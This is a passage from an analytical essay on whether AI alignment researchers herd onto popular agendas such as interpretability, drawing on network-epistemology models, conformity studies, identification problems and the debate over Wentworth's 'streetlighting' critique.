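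Readers received the post well, and it led to a long technical discussion. In one of the most forceful replies, a reader objected that nobody can foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough, so researchers should look for deep problems where experiments give quick feedback. But the same reader agreed that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight, given the figures on junior researchers' projects. Another reader thought interpretability's supporters had been making much the same promises for over seven years without results to match the effort. Some commenters defended the post's conclusions, and others suggested researchers pay more attention to mathematical theories of deep learning.

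Fear of losing friends or funding evidently did not prevent this critique. The survey result about the field as a whole also weighs against the worry about funding, because a funder would probably be more alarmed to hear that the field is not on track than that one agenda is overrated. But the respondents answered anonymously, and people may be more careful under their own names.

The discussion does suggest that criticism takes a lot of work to write. The forceful critic of the post complained that it mixed sensible arguments with unjustified assertions, and said the best way to change the field's priorities would be to explain clearly why other directions deserve work. The post's author replied that the post already listed several, and planned to argue for governance and coordination in another. It is reasonable to ask for such an explanation from someone who wants to redirect a field.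 But Ravi, who only thinks that interpretability will not deliver, would have to become an expert on a second agenda before he could answer such a critic.

We can't tell from one well-received post how many others went unwritten. Its author favoured governance and coordination work, and may have had less to lose than someone whose job was interpretability. Arb Research found that technical critiques of agendas are fairly rare. This may be because people keep their doubts private, or because few people have doubts they consider worth weeks of writing.

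The threshold example can be roughly tested. If many researchers had been waiting for somebody else to criticize interpretability first, a popular critique in 2023 should have encouraged them to speak, and an anonymous survey soon afterwards should have found that many privately thought poorly of the field. Instead, respondents to AE Studio's survey the following spring ranked interpretability near the top. Some doubters may have needed to see more than one critic before speaking, or may not have taken the survey, but the result is easier to explain if private doubters were a minority.

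### Telling researchers what their colleagues think

If researchers do misjudge one another's opinions, publishing those opinions could help, though how they are published matters. Schroeder and Prentice had 452 first-year students attend one of two kinds of discussion soon after they arrived at Princeton. One was about how students overestimate their peers' comfort with drinking, and the other was about making responsible decisions. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking significantly less than the second. The first kind of discussion seemed to work mainly by weakening the pressure to follow the drinking norm, because students learned that their peers did not all support it.

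A survey of agendas that publishes only an average ranking could encourage herding. A newcomer who sees theory in last place may conclude that it is not worth pursuing, when the ranking shows only that it is unpopular. Publishing the full range of answers would be more useful. If 30% of researchers consider the leading agenda unpromising, a doubter who felt alone will learn how many others agree, and everyone else will learn that there are objections to look for.

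The survey could also ask about narrower claims, such as whether a particular method will detect deception in the most capable models within two years. It could include people who have recently left the agenda. Respondents could give the main reason for their answer in a sentence or two. Ravi could then record his doubt in a few minutes, without writing a full critique or proposing an alternative.

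## How communication networks can end disagreement too early

Even if Ravi and all his colleagues published every result and every doubt, their field could still abandon a good agenda. Evidence about an agenda arrives only while somebody is working on it, so if everyone stops because of a few unlucky early results, nobody produces the later results that would have corrected the mistake. Philosophers and economists study this problem in network epistemology, which models how a group's beliefs depend on who shares results with whom.

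### Four researchers and two unlucky results

The standard model comes from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) applied it to science. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, they use whichever method they think is better and see their own results and those of their neighbours in the network. They use Bayes' rule to update their odds that the new method is better after each result from it. Results from the old method don't change these odds.

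Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers who initially put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two think it is probably better, so only they test it. The new treatment is better, but each test still has a 40% chance of a discouraging result, and both tests come out badly. A discouraging result would have a 60% chance if the treatment were worse, so each one multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again.

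The chance of this happening in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Over all rounds, four researchers who share everything will abandon the better treatment 44% of the time.

The same four people could instead be connected in a ring, where each sees the results of only two others, with Omar and Priya on opposite sides. The table shows what they believe after the same two bad results if Priya's next three tests go well.

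| | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 33% | 18% | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Noor | 49% | 30% | 39% | 49% | 59% |
| Omar | 51% | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Priya | 66% | 56% | 66% | 74% | 81% |

Priya doesn't see Omar's bad result, so she stays above 50% and tests again. By the fifth round Noor has joined her, and Omar, Noor's neighbour, starts to see new evidence. Priya needed some luck, because one more bad result in the second round would have stopped her. But from that point the ring has at least a one in three chance of settling on the better treatment, while the fully connected group has no chance.

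Unlike people in an information cascade, these four share real data, and they interpret it correctly. After two bad results, Priya is right to give the abandoned treatment a 46% chance of being better. They fail because nobody gathers more evidence. Publishing reasons can end a cascade, but here somebody has to run another test. A funder might easily persuade Priya to run it, since she still gives the treatment nearly an even chance.

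This failure happens in only one direction, because people who use a worse new method keep collecting results until they find out that it is worse. The model can therefore explain how a field neglects a promising new agenda, but not how it keeps pursuing an unpromising one that it is actively testing.

Research on stomach ulcers may have gone wrong in this way. Two bacteriologists proposed in 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers, and other scientists later reported seeing bacteria in the stomach. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that the earlier sightings were contamination. He had used a stain that was poor at detecting the bacterium responsible. Most researchers turned to stomach acid, and few seriously investigated bacteria again until the late 1970s. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel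 Prize in 2005 for showing that a bacterium was the main cause of ulcers.

### Rings, wheels and complete networks

Zollman simulated larger groups in which the new method was better and everyone started with a random opinion. A run failed when everybody had gone back to the old method, and succeeded when everybody was more than 99.99% sure of the new one. Zollman compared three networks:

- In a ring, or cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours.
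- A wheel is a ring with one extra link for most members, because everyone also exchanges results with a single researcher at the hub.
- In a complete network, everyone sees everything.

Over 10,000 runs for each group size, the ring was the most reliable, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The order for speed was the reverse. The wheel has a hub whose bad luck reaches everybody at once, but a hub isn't necessary for low reliability, since the complete network did worse than the wheel even though all its members are equally central.

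Zollman then simulated every possible network of three to six researchers. For groups of six, the best predictor of failure was density, the share of possible links that exist. Whether some people had many more links than others made no clear difference. The effect of density was modest, since all the six-person networks succeeded between 80% and 90% of the time. A small gain in reliability could also take many extra rounds.

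Dense networks failed more often because they kept everyone's beliefs close together. The last person still using the new method in a complete six-person network was almost three times as likely to give up in the next round as the last user in the most reliable network.

Stubborn opinions can prevent early agreement, just as sparse links can. If Priya had started out 80% sure of the new treatment, two bad results would have left her at 64%, and she would have kept testing even after seeing everyone's data. Simulations of seven-person groups show the same effect. The ring does best when people hold their first opinions lightly, and the complete network does best when they hold them very firmly. A ring of stubborn people often still disagrees after 10,000 rounds.

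A group therefore needs transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for each option to be tested and then ends. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) compares ways to achieve this and warns that they can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. According to Zollman's (2025) review of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, some of them are also especially likely to split a community into opposing camps.

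### How narrow the effect is

Zollman's two methods had success rates of 50% and 50.1%. Each researcher tried their preferred method 1,000 times a round, but the difference is so small that a batch of 1,000 trials favours the wrong method about 46% of the time.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with easier problems. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time. At that rate, one batch of 1,000 trials makes the better method look worse about 25% of the time. The advantage vanished when the better method succeeded 52.5% of the time, which lowers the chance of a misleading batch to about 5%.

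The network also mattered less in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, researchers in the complete network chose the better method 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Those in the ring chose it every time but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse links help only when a small group has little data and must choose between very similar options.

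Even then, they doubt that researchers should share less, because a group short of data would be ignoring some of what it has. They recommend having some people keep testing the less promising option, or requiring more data before anyone rejects a method. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. If they do this often enough, complete networks do better than rings.

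In a 2025 review, Zollman accepts that diversity helps mainly with hard problems. Experiments with people have had mixed results. Zollman reports experiments in which limiting what people could see sometimes improved a group's search by making it more varied. But in an experiment by Mason and Watts, groups of 16 searched a map for the highest payoff, and groups earned more when information had fewer steps to travel between members.

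### Whether alignment research is in the difficult range

Alignment research resembles the difficult cases in that rival agendas are hard to tell apart and researchers get little data per round. A project can take months and produce only one or two informative findings.

Group size is harder to compare. The 620 staff in the 2025 headcount far outnumber the ten people in most of the simulations, but the effect of luck depends on how many people test the new method. About half of each simulated group starts out on it, so a group of 100 runs about 50 batches of tests in the first round, and good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The 2025 headcount includes eight people at organisations devoted to agent foundations. If their first results were disappointing, the field would be judging the agenda on the work of very few people, however many others were watching. Small agendas therefore seem to be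 in the range where bad luck matters, while interpretability, with far more researchers, probably isn't.

Permanent abandonment is less likely in alignment than in the model, partly because work on one agenda can produce evidence about another, whereas in the model using the old method produces no evidence about the new one. New researchers also enter alignment every year, and some may try an idea that others have dropped. Decades of neglect, as with ulcers, are therefore a more realistic danger than permanent loss.

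Cutting communication would still be a poor remedy. If each round is a six-month project, the 20 rounds that the complete network of 100 needed would take ten years, and the 1,977 rounds that the ring needed would take almost a thousand years. Much more capable systems may arrive within a few years, so the field would do better to share everything and pay a few people to keep testing unpopular agendas.

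### When researchers prefer to agree

The researchers in these models care only about which method works. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added a wish to match one's neighbours. In their model, the payoff a researcher expects from a method is

expected success rate + k × (neighbours who use it − neighbours who use the other method)

where k measures how much the researcher wants to conform. They simulated groups of ten in randomly drawn networks, with success rates of 50% and 55%. With no wish to conform, the groups settled on the better method 96% of the time. When k was 0.1, they all used the better method only 55% of the time.

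That is a very strong wish to conform. If one more neighbour uses the first method than the second, the first gains 0.2 in relative payoff. This outweighs a difference of 20 percentage points in success rate, and the real difference was only 5. When k was 0.0005, nine neighbours who all used the same method could outweigh a difference of only about one point, and the groups chose correctly 96% of the time. The model therefore gives little reason to worry about a slight preference for agreement, but nobody has measured how strongly alignment researchers prefer to agree.

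Conformity did more damage when there were more methods to choose from. With k at 0.5 and one method better than the rest, groups found the best of three methods 34% of the time, the best of four 25% and the best of five 19%, which is about as often as they would have by guessing. Without conformity, they found the best of five more than 88% of the time. Arb Research lists about 70 alignment agendas, which suggests that the field could be vulnerable if its researchers strongly prefer to agree.

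In some runs, everyone used the worse method even though some privately believed the other was better. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this to the introduction of variolation, an early smallpox inoculation, in eighteenth-century England. The physician Charles Maitland had overseen the procedure on Lady Mary Wortley Montagu's son in Turkey and knew that it worked, but hesitated to perform it in front of his English colleagues.

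They also simulated two tightly knit groups joined by a single link. When members strongly wanted to conform, the groups ended up using different methods in 25% to 50% of runs. The person linking the groups could see the other group's data and learn which method was better, but kept using the same method as close colleagues. Those colleagues therefore never saw the better method tested.

### How credit can spread researchers out

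A wish for recognition can have the opposite effect. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens argued that science benefits from the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets the credit. Someone who cares about credit has a reason to work on a method that is less likely to succeed if few others are trying it.

Suppose ten researchers must each choose between methods A and B. Exactly one method can work, and there is a 70% chance that it is A. Each researcher using the workable method has an independent 30% chance of solving the problem, and all of them are equally likely to solve it first.

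| How people choose | Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that somebody solves the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the likelier method | 10 | 0 | 68% |
| Everyone seeks the most credit | 8 | 2 | 81% |
| A planner seeks the best chance of a solution | 6 | 4 | 85% |

With eight people on A and two on B, nobody can expect to get more credit by switching. Self-interest doesn't produce the best division, but the group has a much better chance of success than if everyone had picked the more promising method.

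Zollman objects that this arrangement requires some scientists to pursue theories they believe are wrong. Sparse links keep the group spread across theories while everyone works on what they think is best. In alignment, the priority rule also has a practical problem, because it works only if people can recognise a solution when somebody finds one, which may take years. In the meantime, researchers get credit for publishing papers and impressing employers, both of which are often easier on a popular agenda.

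### Simulated scientists and teams of AI agents

*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) simulated scientists who ran experiments, trained small neural networks as theories of the results, and copied parts of one another's theories. When they favoured copying the theories that seemed most successful, they explored a narrower range of ideas. They were good at discarding poor theories but failed to find better ones, and became more overconfident, especially on complex problems.

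The scientists judged theories by how well they fitted the data collected so far, but a theory could fit them well and still fail elsewhere. Alignment researchers face a similar danger when they copy whichever method does best on a proxy task. Sharing results faster would not reveal that a proxy was misleading if everyone used the same one.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reports experiments in which groups of 16 AI agents played the Mason and Watts search game. Each agent ran the language model gpt-oss-120b and could see the results of three neighbours. In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, the agent's first choice was the exact centre of the map, so the group wasted its first round. Adding one sentence that told agents to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.44 points out of 100. The average payoff differed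 by less than 3 points across the eight networks.

Shorter paths did help when the agents started at random, which counts against a general rule that sparse contact is better. But all eight networks had the same number of links, so the experiment couldn't test density. The agents also copied their neighbours in 77% to 86% of cases, compared with 54% for people, and ended up much closer together on the map. The starting point may matter in alignment too, since many newcomers start by learning interpretability skills from the same curriculum.

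Independence also helped in *The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where AI agents looked for formulas to fit scientific data. Each team could make 50 calls to a small language model. Ten agents working separately did much better on average than one agent making all 50 calls, though part of the gain may have come from starting afresh more often. Five agents working separately produced a median of 8.5 different kinds of formula per problem, compared with 7 for five fully connected agents and 2 for five agents in a ring.

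The ring was the best arrangement in Zollman's model but the worst in the study by Shi and colleagues. Their agents took turns in the ring, each reading the previous agent's latest answer, whereas Zollman's researchers all worked at the same time. The fully connected teams fitted the data about as well as the independent ones when a selection rule could choose from everything they had proposed, but clearly worse when the answer had to come from the final round. An organisation that shares ideas freely can therefore benefit from keeping a record of abandoned ideas and revisiting them.

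### The field's hubs and shared offices

Much of the alignment field is physically and socially close. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers and funders who live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, mainly London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Colleagues are often also close friends or partners. Many post first on LessWrong, and the Alignment Forum admits new members only after existing members trust them. A small group of donors linked to effective altruism funds many of the training programmes and research groups. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

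An article in Transformer warns that people in such a setting can mistake groupthink for truth, and that research concentrates on a few topics, such as mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. He may be right, but the article relies on interviews and published opinions. Nobody seems to have mapped who reads or talks to whom in alignment research, so the density of the real network is unknown.

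Close contact also has benefits. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time at the pace of AI development. People who already know one another can exchange results within a day and don't have to check strangers' credentials.

Dense networks can spread refutations just as quickly. In Zollman's model, a group always ends up rejecting a new method that is worse, and more links speed up the rejection. More links do harm only when early tests of a good method happen to go badly. If most new alignment ideas turn out to be wrong, which seems likely, the field probably gains more from rejecting bad ideas quickly than it loses by dropping an occasional good one. It could reduce that loss by retesting any idea that failed after only a few tests.

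Dense communication networks also help when someone is trying to mislead the group. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some agents simply push their own view, and more connected groups resist them better. This matters in alignment research because companies have a commercial interest in how safe their methods appear.

Corrections may reach fewer people than the original claim. Zollman's review describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which people accept and pass on a retraction only if they first accepted the false result. A refutation on LessWrong may therefore reach most people who discussed the original post there but miss a student who heard the claim in a course.

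### New groups outside the community

The field is also becoming less uniform as it grows, since most of the new conference authors work outside the dedicated safety organisations. This can make the network much sparser even if people within each group keep in close contact. If 100 fully connected people split into two groups of 50 that stop talking to each other, slightly more than half of the links disappear. If one group then drops a method after an unlucky result, the other may still be testing it.

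Separate groups help each other only if they eventually learn of each other's results, and in alignment research they often don't. Transformer reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. It also quotes one reason that safety researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, for not publishing in those venues: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

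What the groups tell each other also matters. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated two groups of eight agents choosing between two historical theories of burning. On the phlogiston theory, a burning material releases a substance and should get lighter, while on the oxygen theory it takes up oxygen and should get heavier. One group mainly measured gas, and the other measured the change in mass, which was the decisive evidence for the oxygen theory.

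When the groups shared only their estimates of what each theory predicted, those who measured gas continued to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Alignment researchers and outside machine-learning researchers may need to tell each other which agendas they have lost confidence in, as well as their technical results. But they should also give the evidence behind each judgement, so that nobody counts the same evidence twice.

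## Telling herding from justified agreement

Most alignment papers at the leading conferences belong to a few agendas. There are at least four possible reasons: researchers may have copied one another, studied the same evidence, learned the same skills on the same courses, or preferred problems on which they could make visible progress. Only copying is herding, but a list of who works on what could look the same in all four cases.

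### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, named this difficulty the reflection problem. An analyst sees how a group's members behave and wants to know whether the group's average behaviour influences each member or only summarises what they would have done anyway. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the analyst to someone watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Without some knowledge of optics, the watcher can't tell, however long they watch, whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

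A simple version of Manski's model shows why. Suppose that each researcher's chance of choosing interpretability is

chance = personal leaning + β × share of the group on interpretability

Personal leaning covers training, taste and evidence. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures the pull of other people's choices. Averaged over the whole group, the chance equals the share, so

share = average leaning / (1 − β)

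If 60% of a group works on interpretability, the analyst has one equation with two unknowns, so every row of the table fits that figure exactly.

| Pull of others' choices (β) | Average leaning | Share now | Share if a new course raises every leaning by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 60% | 85% |

The last column shows why the answer matters. Where people copy, a small push in either direction spreads.

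More detailed data help only under strict conditions. Suppose the analyst knows how many interpretability courses each fellow has taken. Within a cohort, each extra course goes with a 4-point higher chance of choosing interpretability. Between cohorts, one extra course per person goes with an 8-point higher share of fellows choosing it. If copying explains the difference, then 4/(1 − β) = 8, so β, the strength of copying, is 0.5. But the same figures would arise if nobody copied others' choices and fellows instead picked up skills from well-trained colleagues. Manski's 1991 working paper shows that the calculation also fails if every cohort has the same average number of courses, or if everyone within a cohort has taken the same courses, as is roughly the case in a bootcamp with a fixed curriculum.

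The analyst also has to know whom researchers look to. If the analyst fits a line predicting each person's choice from their group's average, the slope will be exactly 1 for any grouping in which the averages differ, even if the groups are based on month of birth. The slope therefore isn't evidence that members of a group copy one another.

*Homophily-adjusted social influence estimation* (2024) points out that data from a single moment leave out the order of events, so separating influence from similarity takes strong assumptions. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that even a complete record of friendships and dated choices is generally not enough to separate them. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, or they may have become friends through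 a love of roller coasters that came from the same thrill-seeking character that led both to jump. The bridge may also be collapsing, in which case both are right to jump. If a hidden trait brought them together, Joey's jump predicts Ian's later one even if it had no influence on him.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and attribute copying to shared tastes. Shalizi and Thomas simulated people who started with random choices and then kept copying randomly chosen friends, most of whom shared a certain trait with them. The trait had no effect on anyone's choice, yet it came to predict what people chose, and in one run the association later reversed. So if physicists in alignment mostly choose theory and software engineers mostly choose interpretability, the reason may be that their tastes differ or that they copied friends with the same background.

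Agreement can also come from similarity and copying together. Aybas and Jackson (2026) note in *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* that people learn more from watching someone whose preferences resemble their own. But if similar people herd on one action, none of them finds out how well the other actions would have turned out. In the model, mixing with similar people harms learning in sparse networks and improves it in sufficiently dense ones. Evidence that interpretability researchers share a taste therefore wouldn't rule out herding.

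Analysts can make some progress by assuming more. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) outlines a test for cases where people adopt something only once a certain share of their friends have. Once the analyst knows that enough friends have adopted it, knowing any one friend's choice doesn't further help predict the person's own. If friends merely resemble one another, each friend's choice still adds a little information. The test compares pure coordination with pure similarity, and most real groups probably have some of each. Manski concluded in 1991 that behaviour alone is too weak a basis for strong claims, and that researchers also need experiments and people's own accounts of their reasons.

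### Four hard cases

Justified convergence is agreement among people who each assessed good evidence separately, reached the same conclusion because of it, and would have disagreed with that conclusion had the evidence been different. Some agreement is neither justified convergence nor herding.

Two people who read the same flawed paper and join the agenda it supports have not herded, because neither followed the other, but bad evidence cannot justify their agreement. Their agreement doesn't count as two experiments, though it may count for slightly more than one reader's opinion. Suppose a paper has an 80% chance of being sound, and a careful reader has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw if it has one. If one reader finds nothing wrong, the chance that the paper is sound rises to 89%. If a second reader checks separately and also finds nothing, it rises to 94%. But if both readers learned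 to judge papers from the same mentor and miss the same flaws, the second check leaves the chance at 89%.

Herding can be sensible, and it can lead to the right answer. An engineer who joins an agenda because a reliable expert works on it has herded, and so has a crowd that copied and happens to be right. If each person's private signal is right 60% of the time, a cascade is right about 63% of the time, while a majority among 101 separate signals is right about 98% of the time. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a field reached its view in either way. If the agenda proves sound, the outsider should be only 61% confident that people judged separately, but if it proves unsound, about 95% confident that there was a cascade. A field's failure is therefore much stronger evidence about how it reached its view than its success is, at least when nobody was relying on shared flawed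 evidence.

Concentration can also be the best use of a field's people. In the earlier example with two methods and ten researchers, a planner put six people on a method with a 70% chance of being the workable one. If that chance is 90%, the best split is eight and two. Researchers in such a field may well respond to one another's choices, because each needs to know which agendas are already full. They are not herding if they use that knowledge to go where another person would add most.

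### What each explanation predicts

The size of a cluster is weak evidence of why it formed, so a useful test must check for something that one explanation predicts and most of the others don't.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Small public news moves many people at once, and the outcome depends on who chose first | Dates of choices and findings, and what each person could see |
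| Popularity counts | Choices change when the counts change and the content doesn't | A trial that shows newcomers different rankings |
| Deference | People can name someone they trust but can't give the reasons | Interviews about reasons and what would overturn them |
| Reputational herding | Conformity is strongest among juniors and fades once a job is secure | Private and public views of the same people over several years |
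| Pluralistic ignorance | People are more sceptical anonymously than in public, and misjudge their colleagues | The same questions asked in both settings, with guesses about others |
| Dense communication | The field dropped an agenda after few tests, while people who missed the results carried on | A record of the tests and of who heard about them |
| Shared evidence | People who have never met agree, and change their minds when the evidence changes | Views from separate groups, written down before they compare notes |
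| Shared training | People's choices follow the course they happened to take | Random places on oversubscribed courses |
| Selection for tractable work | People without results leave, and those who remain look alike | Records of everyone who started, including those who left |

A sudden turn after modest news is a good sign of a cascade, but someone has to judge how modest the news was. A result that removes an agenda's main assumption should change well-informed people's minds quickly. If the news comes from a famous laboratory, some people may be deferring to the laboratory, and others may be voicing doubts they have had for years. An analyst could ask researchers in advance how much a given result would change their views, then compare their answers with what they do. A herd that persists despite bad news may still be a cascade, because participants in laboratory experiments often stuck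 with long runs of guesses that they had good reason to abandon. Testing whether the outcome depends on who chose first is harder still, because the field's history can't be rerun and alignment has at best a few loosely separate communities to compare, whereas the Music Lab had eight worlds.

If juniors conform more than seniors, they may be protecting their reputations, or they may know less and sensibly rely on others. Comparing their public and private views can help distinguish these explanations, because juniors who have learned from colleagues will also agree with them in private. Seniors are a poor comparison group if employers have already turned away dissenters, because everyone left would agree sincerely and the comparison would not reveal the pressure that produced the agreement.

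Comparing an anonymous survey with public posts can also mislead, because the people who post may be the most enthusiastic. A valid comparison needs anonymous and public answers from the same people.

Interviews will catch only the more careless deference, because a student who followed a mentor into an agenda can learn the mentor's arguments afterwards and recite them perfectly. A harder test is to ask which assumption the case depends on and what the student would do if that assumption failed. This can be unfair to people with long practical experience, who may have good reasons they can't put into words.

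Agreement among groups that have no contact is the best sign of shared evidence, and it can be informative even if each group is a herd. Suppose five such groups each form a cascade from signals that are each correct 60% of the time. Each cascade multiplies the odds for the agenda it settles on by 12/7. If all five settle on the same one, the odds are (12/7)^5, or about 15 to 1, a probability of 94%. But groups that have never met may still have used the same online curriculum or asked the same language model for ideas, and they may share a preference for work that is easy to publish.

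The remaining tests also have limits. A trial of forum rankings could show that vote counts affect what newcomers read without showing that they affect careers. If a field dropped an idea after only a few experiments, it may have given up too early, or one failure may have been decisive. Unless a course allocates places at random, its graduates may favour an agenda because their interest in it led them to apply. People who stop working on an agenda may have run out of money or learned that the agenda was bad.

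Shalizi and Thomas suggest comparing explanations of an agenda's popularity with a neutral model, an idea from evolutionary biology. The analyst simulates a field in which people copy at random and no agenda is better than another, then records how concentrated the field becomes on a few agendas. If the real field is similarly concentrated, its concentration gives no reason to think that the popular agenda won on merit.

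### Wentworth's postmortem

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth proposes an explanation for why researchers converge that doesn't depend on them copying each other. He claims that most of the field works on easy problems instead of those most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, where the light is. Wentworth mostly takes the claim for granted, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and tries to explain how the field came to work this way.

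Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice and Bob are new researchers, each with a few months of support. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. She comes to understand why it is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, gets some small but tangible results, and continues, and funders keep paying him. People can easily see that Bob is producing something, but not how much it helps humanity survive. Wentworth notes that this process would favour easy problems whether or not they were the right ones to work on.

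The effect can be large. Suppose 50 newcomers join a tractable agenda every year and 50 join a hard one, and each year 80% of the people on the tractable agenda stay, compared with 40% on the hard one. The agendas level off at about 250 and 83 people. Three quarters of the field then works on the tractable agenda, even though newcomers divide evenly and nobody copied anyone else's choice.

Wentworth adds a similar story about companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI hears from two safety thinkers and adopts the view that leaves room for racing. Wentworth also thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because newcomers turn away from hard problems before anyone can select them out. His example is Carol, who glimpses the core difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge, finds nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She then finds a justification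 or, most often in his view, just doesn't think about the gap, because the people around her act as though her work is useful. Other people's approval is therefore also part of his explanation.

He blames recruitment for the number of Carols. University effective altruism clubs bring in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, but he thinks progress on the core problems takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He would recruit people at that level and let them form a mostly separate community.

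If selection after entry explains the concentration, newcomers should be more evenly spread across agendas than veterans. But according to the 2023 critique of interpretability, too many junior researchers' projects were already on that agenda. If that is right, people are concentrated from the start, and departures can't be the whole explanation. Carol's reaction could account for the rest. So could the available mentors, who have been through the selection themselves and mostly offer projects on what they know.

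### Replies to Wentworth

Several replies dispute that the field is streetlighting. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* objected to the example of Alice and Bob. The commenter argued that theoretical worst-case objections don't rule out a patchwork of partial solutions to either problem, and that people often declare a line of work hopeless after the first apparent hurdle. On this view, Alice may have given up too soon, and Bob's results may be worth something.

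The AI researcher Leo Gao agreed that much everyday alignment work is streetlighting but denied that this discredits the field. He argued that most papers on AI capabilities are useless too, yet capabilities have still advanced alarmingly fast. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and it was unclear at the time whether such models were a step towards general reasoning or an amusing dead end. Gao thought interpretability could likewise turn out either way, which makes it a fair bet. His example also gives a reason not to trust popularity, since by his account the papers that mattered most got little attention when they appeared.

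Wentworth answered that he was complaining about which work becomes popular, not about how much bad work there is. But he largely agreed with Gao about interpretability. Although he still thought 90% of it was poor, he said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. His account therefore explains the popularity of interpretability, the largest agenda by conference papers, less well than the account's general tone suggests.

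In LessWrong's annual review, a critical reviewer of the post argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. If one problem matters ten times as much as another but a researcher is twenty times less likely to make progress on it, the less important problem is the better choice. Wentworth would object that most of the tractable work contributes nothing to aligning systems much smarter than people, so its tractability doesn't matter. The disagreement is therefore about whether partial progress on current models carries over to those systems, and the spread of researchers across agendas can't settle that. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. A more favourable reviewer found the accounts of recruitment and flinching insightful, but thought that people with good research taste can do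 excellent work by following their curiosity.

Another commenter defended empirical work by arguing that theory lacks reliable feedback, and quoted Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, as saying that people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without contact with reality. Someone persuaded by this argument could choose experiments without looking at what others chose.

### Why interpretability is popular

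*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an earlier critique of the field, called mechanistic interpretability probably the field's most broadly respected direction. The post also doubted that mathematical proofs would solve alignment, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment. Anyone can draw that conclusion independently from the history of deep learning, so that history counts as shared evidence.

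*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* suggests instead that companies support interpretability because it is commercially useful. The United States spent heavily on reaching the Moon partly because the same technology could land rockets on Soviet cities, and the post argues that companies likewise gain from tools that reveal inefficiencies inside their models. It cites the designers of Hyena, who used benchmarks from mechanistic interpretability to develop a replacement for a standard language-model component that needs less computation. This example shows that interpretability can be commercially useful, but not that companies support it for that reason. Commenters offered more ordinary causes, which the post's author later acknowledged: interpretability prepares people for normal machine-learning jobs, and AI companies already have the skills to evaluate it.

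None of these causes requires copying, but the post also describes people imitating those who are visibly doing well. Compared with researchers who say the problem is hard and they don't yet know how to approach it, interpretability researchers tend to have more money, more confidence and a growing group of allies.

MIRI's retreat from agent foundations may also have mattered. In reply to Wentworth, a researcher whom MIRI had once supported pointed out that MIRI had pioneered the approach and then all but declared defeat. Many people took this to mean that any similar approach was doomed. The commenter thought they were mistaken, because MIRI had also been poorly organised and had engaged too little with earlier research. If so, people treated one organisation's failure as proof that a whole agenda would fail, which is closer to deference than to a taste for easy problems.

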